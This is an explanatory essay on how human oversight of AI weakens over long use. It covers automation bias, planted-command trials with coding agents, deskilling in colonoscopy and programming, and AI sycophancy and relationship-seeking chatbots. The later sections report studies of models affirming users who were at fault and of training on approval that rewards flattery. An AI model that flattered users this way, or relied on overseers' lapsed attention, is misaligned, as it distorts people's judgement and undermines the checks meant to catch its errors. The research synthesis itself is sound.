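The recruiter's oversight can get worse even if her assistant has no memory and the provider never trains or updates it after its first day, because most of the four conditions depend on her and on the people around her.

Causal power is the most durable condition. The override button works as well in June 2029 as it did in January 2028. The overview by Sterz and colleagues lists only time pressure as weakening it, for example when an operator has a split second to press a button. Hiring managers can also weaken it if they start calling candidates as soon as the shortlist appears, because the recruiter's corrections then arrive too late to matter.

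She can lose epistemic access without anyone hiding anything from her, because she reads fewer CVs and so knows less about the applicants the assistant ranks low. Baum and Laux describe a subtler loss, with the example of a clinician who oversees a warning system in an intensive care unit. After long experience with the system, the clinician comes to see dangerous developments in her patients much as it represents them. She can still overrule an alarm, but her judgement now comes partly from the system she is checking. Baum and Laux call this hybrid intelligence, and their test for it is whether a person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means.

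Hybrid intelligence can be valuable. For example, a display that marks the edges of a tumour lets a surgeon see something she couldn't see alone. But it is a problem for oversight, because a person's check on a system is more useful when it is independent of that system. If the recruiter's idea of a strong applicant has drifted towards the assistant's rankings, she could go back to reading every CV and still agree with nearly every score, including the wrong ones.

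Self-control can fail much faster. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in the United States. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under twenty minutes, long enough for its operator to stop supervising it, and it alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the collision. The recruiter has far more time for each decision than the operator had, but she has to stay attentive for eighteen months.

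Intentions may be the hardest to observe. Sterz and colleagues draw on the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, who described "learned carelessness". When a system works reliably, it is rational to pay attention to other things, and if nothing bad happens for some time, people become careless. Sterz and colleagues think this could count as either a failure of self-control or a change in intentions. The recruiter might begin by wanting to catch mistakes and end up wanting to clear the queue by Friday. Her employer can encourage this without meaning to. If she has to write a report after every override, she may let a wrong score stand because she can't think of a good enough explanation.

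*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and theories of work design, suggests that overseers are more likely to have fitting intentions if their work is motivating and satisfying. It acknowledges that a designer may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests.

A simple test would distinguish between some of these failures. Suppose the employer tells the recruiter that one of tomorrow's fifty scores is badly wrong. If she finds it, she can still recognise a mistake and had just stopped looking. If she reads all fifty applications carefully and can't find it, she lacks epistemic access, perhaps because she has lost a skill, and asking her to be more careful won't help.

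### What earlier research found about overseers

Doubts about human oversight are older than the AI Act. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green argued that the evidence supported none of these approaches, since most studies had found that people were bad at judging when an algorithm was wrong.

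Some of his examples come from policing and the courts. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake and frequently overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, which increased the number of people in jail. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. The usual remedies did not work reliably. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output did not eliminate automation bias, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

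Green's other objection was that oversight policies make bad systems look acceptable and shift the blame to the people operating them. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies blamed the officers, and the police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" detective work. Green thought the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the detective. He argued that if officials don't trust an algorithm unless people often override it, they should improve it or stop using it.

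That conclusion is sound for a system with known and frequent faults, but less convincing for a good system that occasionally fails in unexpected ways, since an overseer may be the only person in a position to notice. Green also mentioned a counterexample from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he left open how far research could improve oversight. Much of his evidence concerns simple risk scores, so it is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to algorithms, though it is still more useful as a guide to people. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), still warns that adding a human doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability.

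### An experiment with hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested overseers in a setting close to the recruiter's. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured whether they paid back money. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

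In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues divided the professionals into three groups. One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The third received them from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals knew which kind of system they had, and the researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

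The advice influenced both groups equally, so the warning made no visible difference. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. Those advised by the fair system showed no such preference, while those advised by the generic system discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences still affected decisions in all three groups, so oversight added their biases without removing the system's.

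The professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues followed the systems rather little, which is the opposite of automation bias. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. A person can thus reject much of what a system recommends and still absorb its prejudice. An overseer who read Article 14 and watched herself only for automation bias would have been looking for the wrong problem.

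Of the four conditions, the professionals had causal power, because the choice was theirs, and they knew the most important fact about the system. Their intentions were probably the weak point. The researchers paid them according to how well their chosen applicants had performed, and the generic system was the more accurate of the two, so fairness could cost them money. In later interviews, thirteen participants generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, which suggests that they knew about the bias but not what to do about it.

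Adding up numbers is a crude substitute for doing a job. The participants were all new to these systems, and twelve choices in one sitting can't show how oversight changes with experience. Someone who distrusts a system at first may come to rely on it after months of good results, or may learn which of its recommendations to question.

### How programmers change their supervision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence on how oversight changes with experience, based on use of the programming agent Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. By default at that time, the agent asked for permission before each action. Users could also let it take all actions without asking, and they could interrupt it while it was working.

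Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does between an instruction and its next stop.) In Baum and Laux's terms, many users had moved from being a gate to being a switch: they had stopped approving each action in advance and instead interrupted the agent as it worked.

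Anthropic concludes that experienced users changed how they supervised instead of giving up supervision. They no longer approved every step, but they watched the work and stepped in when something needed correcting. The Decoder, a technology news site, instead emphasized that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, because interruptions nearly doubled with experience, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without one.

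The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the total, because a rising number of interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that users catch more mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, which seems to be real supervision. In another 17%, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had already received enough help, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally.

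There are other explanations for the rise. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so she has less need to interrupt. Once she turns on automatic approval, she can object only by interrupting, so some of the increase may be objections she would previously have made by refusing. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The figures on automatic approval and interruptions include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its results in February, someone had to average about five a day, so such users probably differed from casual users from the start.

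### Planted dangerous commands

The usage data show what people did but not how many errors they missed. Measuring that requires knowing where the errors are. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did programming work in a test environment and received the usual requests for permission. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no real consequences. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

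Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, stopped the command. About 17% did so early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The requests looked the same throughout, so oversight got worse although the system hadn't changed. This decline took hours at most.

Anthropic sells the automated alternative to manual review and published the trial when it made that alternative the default for many customers, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people review badly. That doesn't make the count wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the design. The testers were not protecting their own code, and people may be more careful when a mistake could destroy a week of their work. The testers who had already seen 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue may explain only part of the fall. Even so, ordinary users would have to differ greatly from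 the testers for the 13.6% figure to be reassuring.

Data from real users are consistent with this. Users of one product approved 97% of its requests for permission, but most of those requests were probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would have approved nearly all of them too. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the same product asked them to approve, so they evidently don't approve everything. They may review plans more carefully because plans concern what they want, come up less often and are easier to judge than technical commands.

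### Lapsed vigilance or better supervision

This evidence may mean that people start out careful, see that the system usually works, and stop checking. It may instead mean that they learn that checking every step is a poor use of their attention and begin to supervise more sensibly. Either would explain why experienced programmers turn on automatic approval.

The August trial seems to support the explanation that users become less vigilant, but it also supports the explanation that they adopt a better strategy. If reviewers of individual commands stop so few dangerous ones, a user who gives up this kind of review loses little, and she might gain a good deal by spending the time on the plan and the finished program. Anthropic's internal figures are consistent with the second explanation. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's most difficult tasks doubled,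 while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But a more capable agent would produce the same pattern even if nobody's supervision had improved.

Different kinds of error also call for different supervision. Someone who watches the general direction of the work can notice that an agent is solving the wrong problem and redirect it, but a single command can delete a customer database before she can interrupt. Such actions may be rare. In Anthropic's February study, which also covered agents that other companies had built on its models, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. But one of the study's examples was sending an email to a customer, and a recruitment agent would routinely email applicants.

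The better-strategy reading is therefore plausible for much of programmers' work, but nobody has shown it. Showing it would require planting errors in the same users' work over many months and counting how many the users caught. The August trial counted missed errors, but only within a session, and the February study, which followed experience, didn't count them.

The hopeful reading is much weaker for the recruiter. Programmers can run a program and see whether it works, so they can let an agent proceed and still catch many of its mistakes later. Anthropic itself warns that the shift may be slower, or take a different form, where checking an output requires the same expertise as producing it. A wrongly rejected accountant never gets the interview that could expose the mistake. If the recruiter stops reading rejected applications and nothing else tells her where to look, she is supervising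 less without having a better strategy.

### When a better system lets more errors through

Less supervision might not matter if the system improved quickly enough. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 applications a year. In the first year it makes errors in 2% of them, and the recruiter catches 60% of those errors, so she misses 80. A year later the provider has halved the error rate, but she trusts the assistant more and catches only 15%, so she misses 85.

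| | First year | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors by the assistant | 200 (2%) | 100 (1%) |
| Errors the recruiter catches | 120 (60%) | 15 (15%) |
| Errors that remain | 80 | 85 |

The assistant's error rate halved, but slightly more applicants suffered from its mistakes because the share of errors the overseer missed more than doubled, from 40% to 85%. The number of remaining errors is the number of cases times the error rate times the share of errors she misses. To keep the result from getting worse, she would have had to catch at least 20% of the errors in the second year.

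This reversal can happen only if she was a good overseer to begin with. Had she caught just 30% of the errors in the first year, 140 would have remained. In the second year, only 100 would remain even if she caught none, so applicants would still be better off. Halving the error rate always reduces the remaining errors if the overseer used to catch fewer than half. The testers in Anthropic's trial caught far fewer than half even at the start of a session. Declining vigilance therefore does the most harm where oversight used to work well.

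The calculation leaves out good scores that she wrongly overrules, which would probably become rarer as she intervened less. It also treats all errors as equally serious. The errors that remain in a better system may fall more heavily on a few people, such as applicants with unusual careers, who would then face the same mistake at every company that uses the assistant.

As with the override logs, the drop in justified corrections from 120 to 15 wouldn't show her employer whether she had stopped looking or had less to correct. To find the 85 remaining errors, someone would have to reread the applications without relying on the scores, and would need to be better at recognising a good accountant than the recruiter now is.

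## Losing and keeping the skills that oversight needs

If working with the assistant makes the recruiter worse at judging applicants, she gradually stops being the right person to oversee it. The closest evidence on whether that happens comes from doctors, programmers and students.

### What an overseer has to be good at

Competence to oversee an AI system is the ability to notice when it is going wrong and judge what to do about it. It differs from competence to do the task, such as choosing which accountants to hire without software, and from AI literacy, which is general knowledge about AI. An experienced recruiter who has just started using an AI hiring assistant may not know that it marks applicants down for gaps in their employment.

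In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, she recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it. Synergy requires her to rely on good outputs and correct bad ones, ideally well enough that she and the system together do better than either alone.

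How much of the task an overseer must be able to do herself depends on the errors she is supposed to catch. A statistician who has never hired anyone could discover a bias against women in a hiring assistant's choices, but only someone who can recognise a good accountant would notice that the assistant had wrongly rejected one. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) treat solid knowledge of the field as a precondition for taking over when automation fails. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI erodes the abilities an overseer needs.

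### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) raised this worry in *Ironies of Automation* about the people who supervise automated industrial plants. Once a computer does the routine work, the operator has to watch it and step in when something goes wrong. But physical skills fade without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may therefore have become an inexperienced one. Yet the operator has to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual.

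Training courses don't easily solve this problem. Bainbridge argued that knowledge of this kind develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked, and that people forget much of what they learn in a classroom unless they also do practical exercises. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that former manual operators had and their successors would not. Her "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

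Some of Bainbridge's paper applies only to control rooms, where an operator may have a few minutes or less to respond to a fault. A recruiter can spend an hour on a difficult application, and Bainbridge granted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. But her point about practice applies even when there is plenty of time. The recruiter used to learn from interviewing people she had picked herself, whereas now she mostly learns how good the assistant's choices are.

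Aviation research gives the argument some support. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites research by Casner and colleagues which found that pilots in automated cockpits got worse at the flying skills they seldom practised, especially cognitive ones such as navigation and recalling procedures. Reading CVs is also a cognitive skill, but we can't infer from this how quickly a recruiter would lose it.

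### Doctors looking for polyps

The best-known study of AI and deskilling is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked suspected polyps on the screen but was active only on certain days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the AI arrived. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience. Their unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% of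 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%. That is higher than 22.4% but lower than the doctors' rate before they had AI, although the shortfall could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had got worse at working without it.

The study can't show that AI caused the decline because it had no comparison with similar centres that never introduced AI. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have been more tired as a result. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. The number of advanced adenomas found per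 examination hardly changed.

Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, asked whether such experienced doctors could lose an ability in three months, or had just changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without AI.

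A Norwegian trial tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% afterwards. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI period than before it.

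Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish decline may have been a temporary effect that disappears once doctors stop using AI. This fits the idea of a changed habit. However, the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The margin of error for this group also includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

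A longer Japanese study makes the Polish result harder to explain. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) observed doctors at one centre for three years. Only half of the rooms had AI, so these doctors also worked both with and without it. Their unassisted detection did not decline, and those with high detection rates at the start kept improving. But the study wasn't randomised and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't show whether the doctors it observed would have improved more without AI. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Okumura group wrote that the studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to support a definitive conclusion.

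The Polish study is therefore a warning about an effect that is not yet established. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in that study. But these results shouldn't reassure the recruiter's employer much. A doctor who uses AI still looks at the whole intestine, and the doctors in Poland and Japan also had regular practice without AI. The recruiter has stopped opening most of the CVs, and her assistant is always on.

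### People learning something new

A person can also lack a skill because she never acquired it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, the participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a package of ready-made code for it. Shen and Tamkin gave a random subset an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. After a 35-minute task, everyone took a quiz without AI.

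The AI group scored 50% on average, against 67% for those who had coded by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging (finding out why code fails), a skill that anyone who oversees AI-written code needs.

Scores within the AI group varied a great deal with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average score |
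|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

People who used the assistant to understand the code learned about as much as those without AI. But Shen and Tamkin did not assign participants a way of working, so keener ones may have asked more questions, and a group of two is too small to prove much. Because the quiz came straight after the task, it can't show whether the others would have caught up after a month of using Trio. It also doesn't show that anyone lost a skill they already had.

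*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in larger randomised experiments. In one with 585 people, some practised fractions with an AI assistant that already had the answers, then lost it without warning. They solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who had practised alone. Those who had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But those who reported not using the AI solved 89%, well above the group that never had it, which suggests that how people chose to use it partly reflected their ability or motivation. The experiment took about fifteen minutes and didn't reward correct answers, so some people may just have lost interest when the AI disappeared.

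Other results are more encouraging. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomised experiment, found no evidence that using AI harmed people's later performance without it, and less educated participants did modestly better. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than conventionally trained ones, though the study included only six doctors.

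Trattner explains why short trials can't show whether using a tool has changed a person's abilities. Taking the tool away causes immediate difficulty, but this may be only the inconvenience of working without it. To detect a change in ability, researchers have to wait, test the person on new cases without AI, and compare her with someone who spent the same time practising unaided. The trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues had such a comparison group but no delay. Trattner also describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the study is weaker evidence of causation than the trials, but it covers a much more realistic period.

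### When losing a skill does harm

People with GPS can usually forget how to navigate by the stars without harm. A ship's navigator who has two satellite receivers, and can check them against the coastline when near land, still decides on a course and gets the ship to port. This would change if someone jammed the satellite signal in mid-ocean and nobody on board could use a sextant. Losing the skill is harmless only as long as she can notice when the receivers fail and has another way to reach port.

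A doctor who can no longer recognise the system's errors is in a worse position, because a missed adenoma, unlike a dead satellite receiver, gives no warning. She still wants to protect her patients and has the authority to overrule the system, but when it misses an adenoma, she misses it too. She has lost some of her power to protect her patients, probably without knowing it, and they bear most of the harm.

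If a trainee never learned to find adenomas, a test that compared her with her earlier self would find no decline. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls this failure to learn "never-skilling". The experienced doctor might recover with practice and can at least remember working alone, but the trainee has no such memory by which to notice that something is missing. When the doctor retires and the trainee takes over the oversight, the hospital will no longer have the skills that Bainbridge thought early automation depended on.

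Deskilling therefore harms agency when a person still needs the skill to carry out her intentions or responsibilities, and nothing else would reveal or correct the machine's mistakes. Every lost skill closes off some options, so even the navigator has lost a little agency. But choosing a career also closes off options, and a law that treated every lost skill as an injury would have to forbid ordinary tools such as calculators.

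Skills can also matter to people for their own sake. Bainbridge described the deskilled operator's job as very boring but very responsible, and pointed out that workers' skill is a large part of their status. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the plant to manual control.

### Whether skills move to a higher level

A common reply is that people exchange old skills for more valuable ones. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* lists this as one possible outcome, "restructuring", in which doctors memorise less and spend more effort checking AI output and adapting it to the patient. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (2026) argues that AI will augment doctors, but accepts that relying on it too much may be especially harmful early in their careers. This optimism has good precedents.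 For example, few programmers today can write the numeric instructions that a processor runs, and this hasn't made their programs worse.

Checking the AI's work may still require the old skill. If the software marks a harmless fold as a polyp, the doctor only has to look at the marked spot, but if it misses a polyp, there is no mark to guide her, and she can catch the error only by examining the intestine as carefully as she would have without AI. The recruiter can check the shortlist by reading five CVs, but to find a wrongly rejected accountant she has to read the others. The poor debugging scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial also suggest that people don't automatically get better at checking by leaving the rest of the work to AI.

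Researchers could test the reply by comparing overseers who have spent a year only checking a system's work with others who also kept doing the task themselves. Both groups would use the system on new cases with planted errors, including good applicants it had rejected. If those who only checked caught as many errors as the others, that would be strong evidence that the skill had moved to a higher level. A small study that failed to find a difference wouldn't be enough.

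Someone could be worse at doing the task alone and still be good at catching the system's mistakes. So testing people without the system wouldn't settle the question, and the colonoscopy studies don't refute the reply.

### Staying competent when the law sets no interval

The AI Act requires the recruiter's employer to choose a competent overseer but doesn't specify when to test her again. An auditor can verify that the employer appointed and trained someone much more easily than that she can still do the job. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) calls such procedure "a poor proxy".

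Checklists tend to have the same weakness. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives examples of checklist items, such as whether the overseer has received adequate training and whether there is a stop button. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for recruitment systems, including whether overseers have had training or documentation and what level of AI literacy they need. The recruiter's employer could give good answers in June 2029 by citing a course she took in January 2028.

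Her everyday results with AI are not a reliable guide to her unaided skill either. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people performed systematically better with AI than they did without it afterwards.

The employer would need a standard and a record of how she did at the start to know whether she is still competent. It could give her forty applications without scores in January 2028 and compare her decisions with those of a panel of experienced recruiters. It could then give her another forty with the assistant's scores, some of them wrong. Later tests would use new applications. If she still did well without scores but failed to notice the wrong scores, she would probably be trusting the assistant too much, and the employer could change her workload or hide the scores until she had decided. If she did badly on both tests, she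 would need practice.

The research gives little guidance on how often to test. The Polish doctors' results fell within three months, while the Japanese study found no decline in three years. Airlines regularly retest pilots, and an employer could reasonably start with a test every few months, then test less often if the results held up. But a test shows only what a worker can do when she knows someone is checking. Planting errors in her daily work would be more realistic, though Bainbridge warned against artificially making a system fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

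Testing alone won't maintain a skill. Mitchell and colleagues want deployers to rotate overseers and have procedures that preserve their knowledge of the field. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The recruiter could similarly read 30 of every 300 applications before seeing their scores. At three minutes each, this would take an hour and a half per vacancy. It would give her regular practice and her employer a record of where she and the assistant disagreed. But it would also use up some of the time the employer bought the assistant to save, and the Act doesn't specify whether "necessary" support includes time for this practice.

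## Influence, attachment and dependence in long use

Regular practice might preserve the recruiter's skills, but a machine can change what a person believes or wants even if she keeps all her skills. Suppose the consultant who handed her calendar to an AI assistant asks it whether she was wrong to miss her brother's birthday. It replies that she was protecting her time and has nothing to apologise for. She had half intended to call him and now doesn't, even though nobody at the software company wanted to come between them.

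### Persuasion, manipulation, sycophancy and dependence

Persuasion changes people's minds by giving them reasons. Simon (2026) explains in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that people can inspect and reject these reasons, whereas manipulation avoids that process by deceiving them. Deception is the clearest form of manipulation but probably not the only one. An offer made when someone is exhausted may contain nothing false and still succeed only because she is too tired to think. Manipulation is therefore better defined as influence that bypasses a person's judgement.

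Nobody forms their values alone, so influence is compatible with autonomy if the person can assess the reasons she is given and would still accept the influence if she knew how it worked. The second condition is close to John Christman's test for whether a desire is a person's own. A doctor who frightens a smoker with accurate figures meets both conditions. If a chatbot begs users not to log off because its maker earns more from long sessions, most people would not accept that influence once they knew the reason for it. Influence can also change the standards a person uses to judge it, so it also matters whether she still hears from anyone who disagrees.

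A system can be sycophantic even when it disagrees with what the user literally says. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes "social sycophancy", in which a system affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. For example, if a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the assistant answers that she did what was right for her, the assistant is disagreeing with her but still flattering her.

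An assistant that tells a user what she would like to think can make her overconfident, because an adviser's agreement is evidence only if he would have been less likely to agree had she been wrong. Suppose the consultant thinks there is a 50% chance that she treated her brother fairly. A candid friend would approve in 90% of the cases where she was right and 10% of those where she was wrong, so his approval should raise her confidence to 90%. If an assistant would approve in 90% and 51% of these cases, its approval should raise her confidence to only 64%. But if she trusts the assistant as much as she would the friend, her confidence will still rise to 90%.

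Dependence can simply mean needing something, as the paralysed woman needs the system she speaks through, and there is nothing wrong with that. The worrying kind is what Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, call problematic use, a pattern that a person finds difficult to regulate and that interferes with other parts of her life. Heavy use alone doesn't qualify, since a programmer may use an agent for eight hours a day and have no trouble leaving it alone at the weekend.

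### How approval and memory can strengthen sycophancy

A company can make its assistant more sycophantic without intending to. Developers often build preference models, which score replies during training, from people's choices between two replies to the same message. If people choose the more flattering reply even slightly more often, the training rewards flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return to the assistant that gave them.

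Short-term approval is also a poor guide to what people will like later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) found that people initially rated a chatbot that sought a relationship with them 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than one that kept its distance. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A company that collects ratings mainly from first conversations would overestimate how much its users will enjoy such a chatbot in the long run.

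Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on approval could explain this, but companies may also have deliberately chosen a friendlier tone. The effect of training on approval probably varies, since the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did little to increase disempowering answers.

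Memory could strengthen sycophancy in another way. If the assistant has stored the consultant's complaint that her brother is demanding, it starts on her side the next time she mentions him, and her reaction to its sympathetic reply may lead it to store another note. In *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), Fabes, Martin and Costanzo point out that people who use a chatbot with memory are responding partly to a version of it that their own past behaviour helped create. By the consultant's five-hundredth conversation, her assistant may behave considerably differently from how it did in the tenth.

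Fabes and colleagues offer a framework but no new data, and the best experiment so far, by Kirk and colleagues, gives their idea little support. It randomly gave some participants a chatbot that could use their earlier conversations. People noticed the difference, rating this chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without one. Memory made no difference to how engaging or likeable they found the chatbot and little difference to most other outcomes, though they saw it as slightly more of a friend. The trial measured people's reactions, not how often the chatbot agreed with them, so it doesn't settle whether memory makes an assistant more sycophantic.

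### One conversation with a flatterer

Cheng and colleagues first measured how common social sycophancy is. They gave 11 models requests for advice and compared their replies with people's. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer had behaved badly, but the models affirmed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

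They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where people had less at stake and knew only what the researchers had told them. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those who received sycophantic advice, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received critical advice.

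People often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "honest", and flattery is harder to discount when people don't recognize it. The consultant might ask a friend for sympathy and the assistant for a neutral opinion, and get sympathy from both.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition was hard to create because people tended to read supposedly neutral replies as mild approval. The models were also older than today's, and participants reported their intentions after a single exposure, but nobody checked whether they acted on them.

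### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

The strongest evidence on longer use comes from the randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers created five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, talked about its feelings and showed an interest in the user's life. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to make a trait stronger or weaker. The trial also varied the topic, with some participants discussing personal matters and others British politics.

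Compared with the versions that avoided a relationship, the relationship-seeking versions raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 and their feeling of being understood by 10 points. Over the month, this sadness increased while the feeling of being understood declined. People grew less impressed with the relationship-seeking versions, but those who had used them expressed more interest in finding AI companionship in future.

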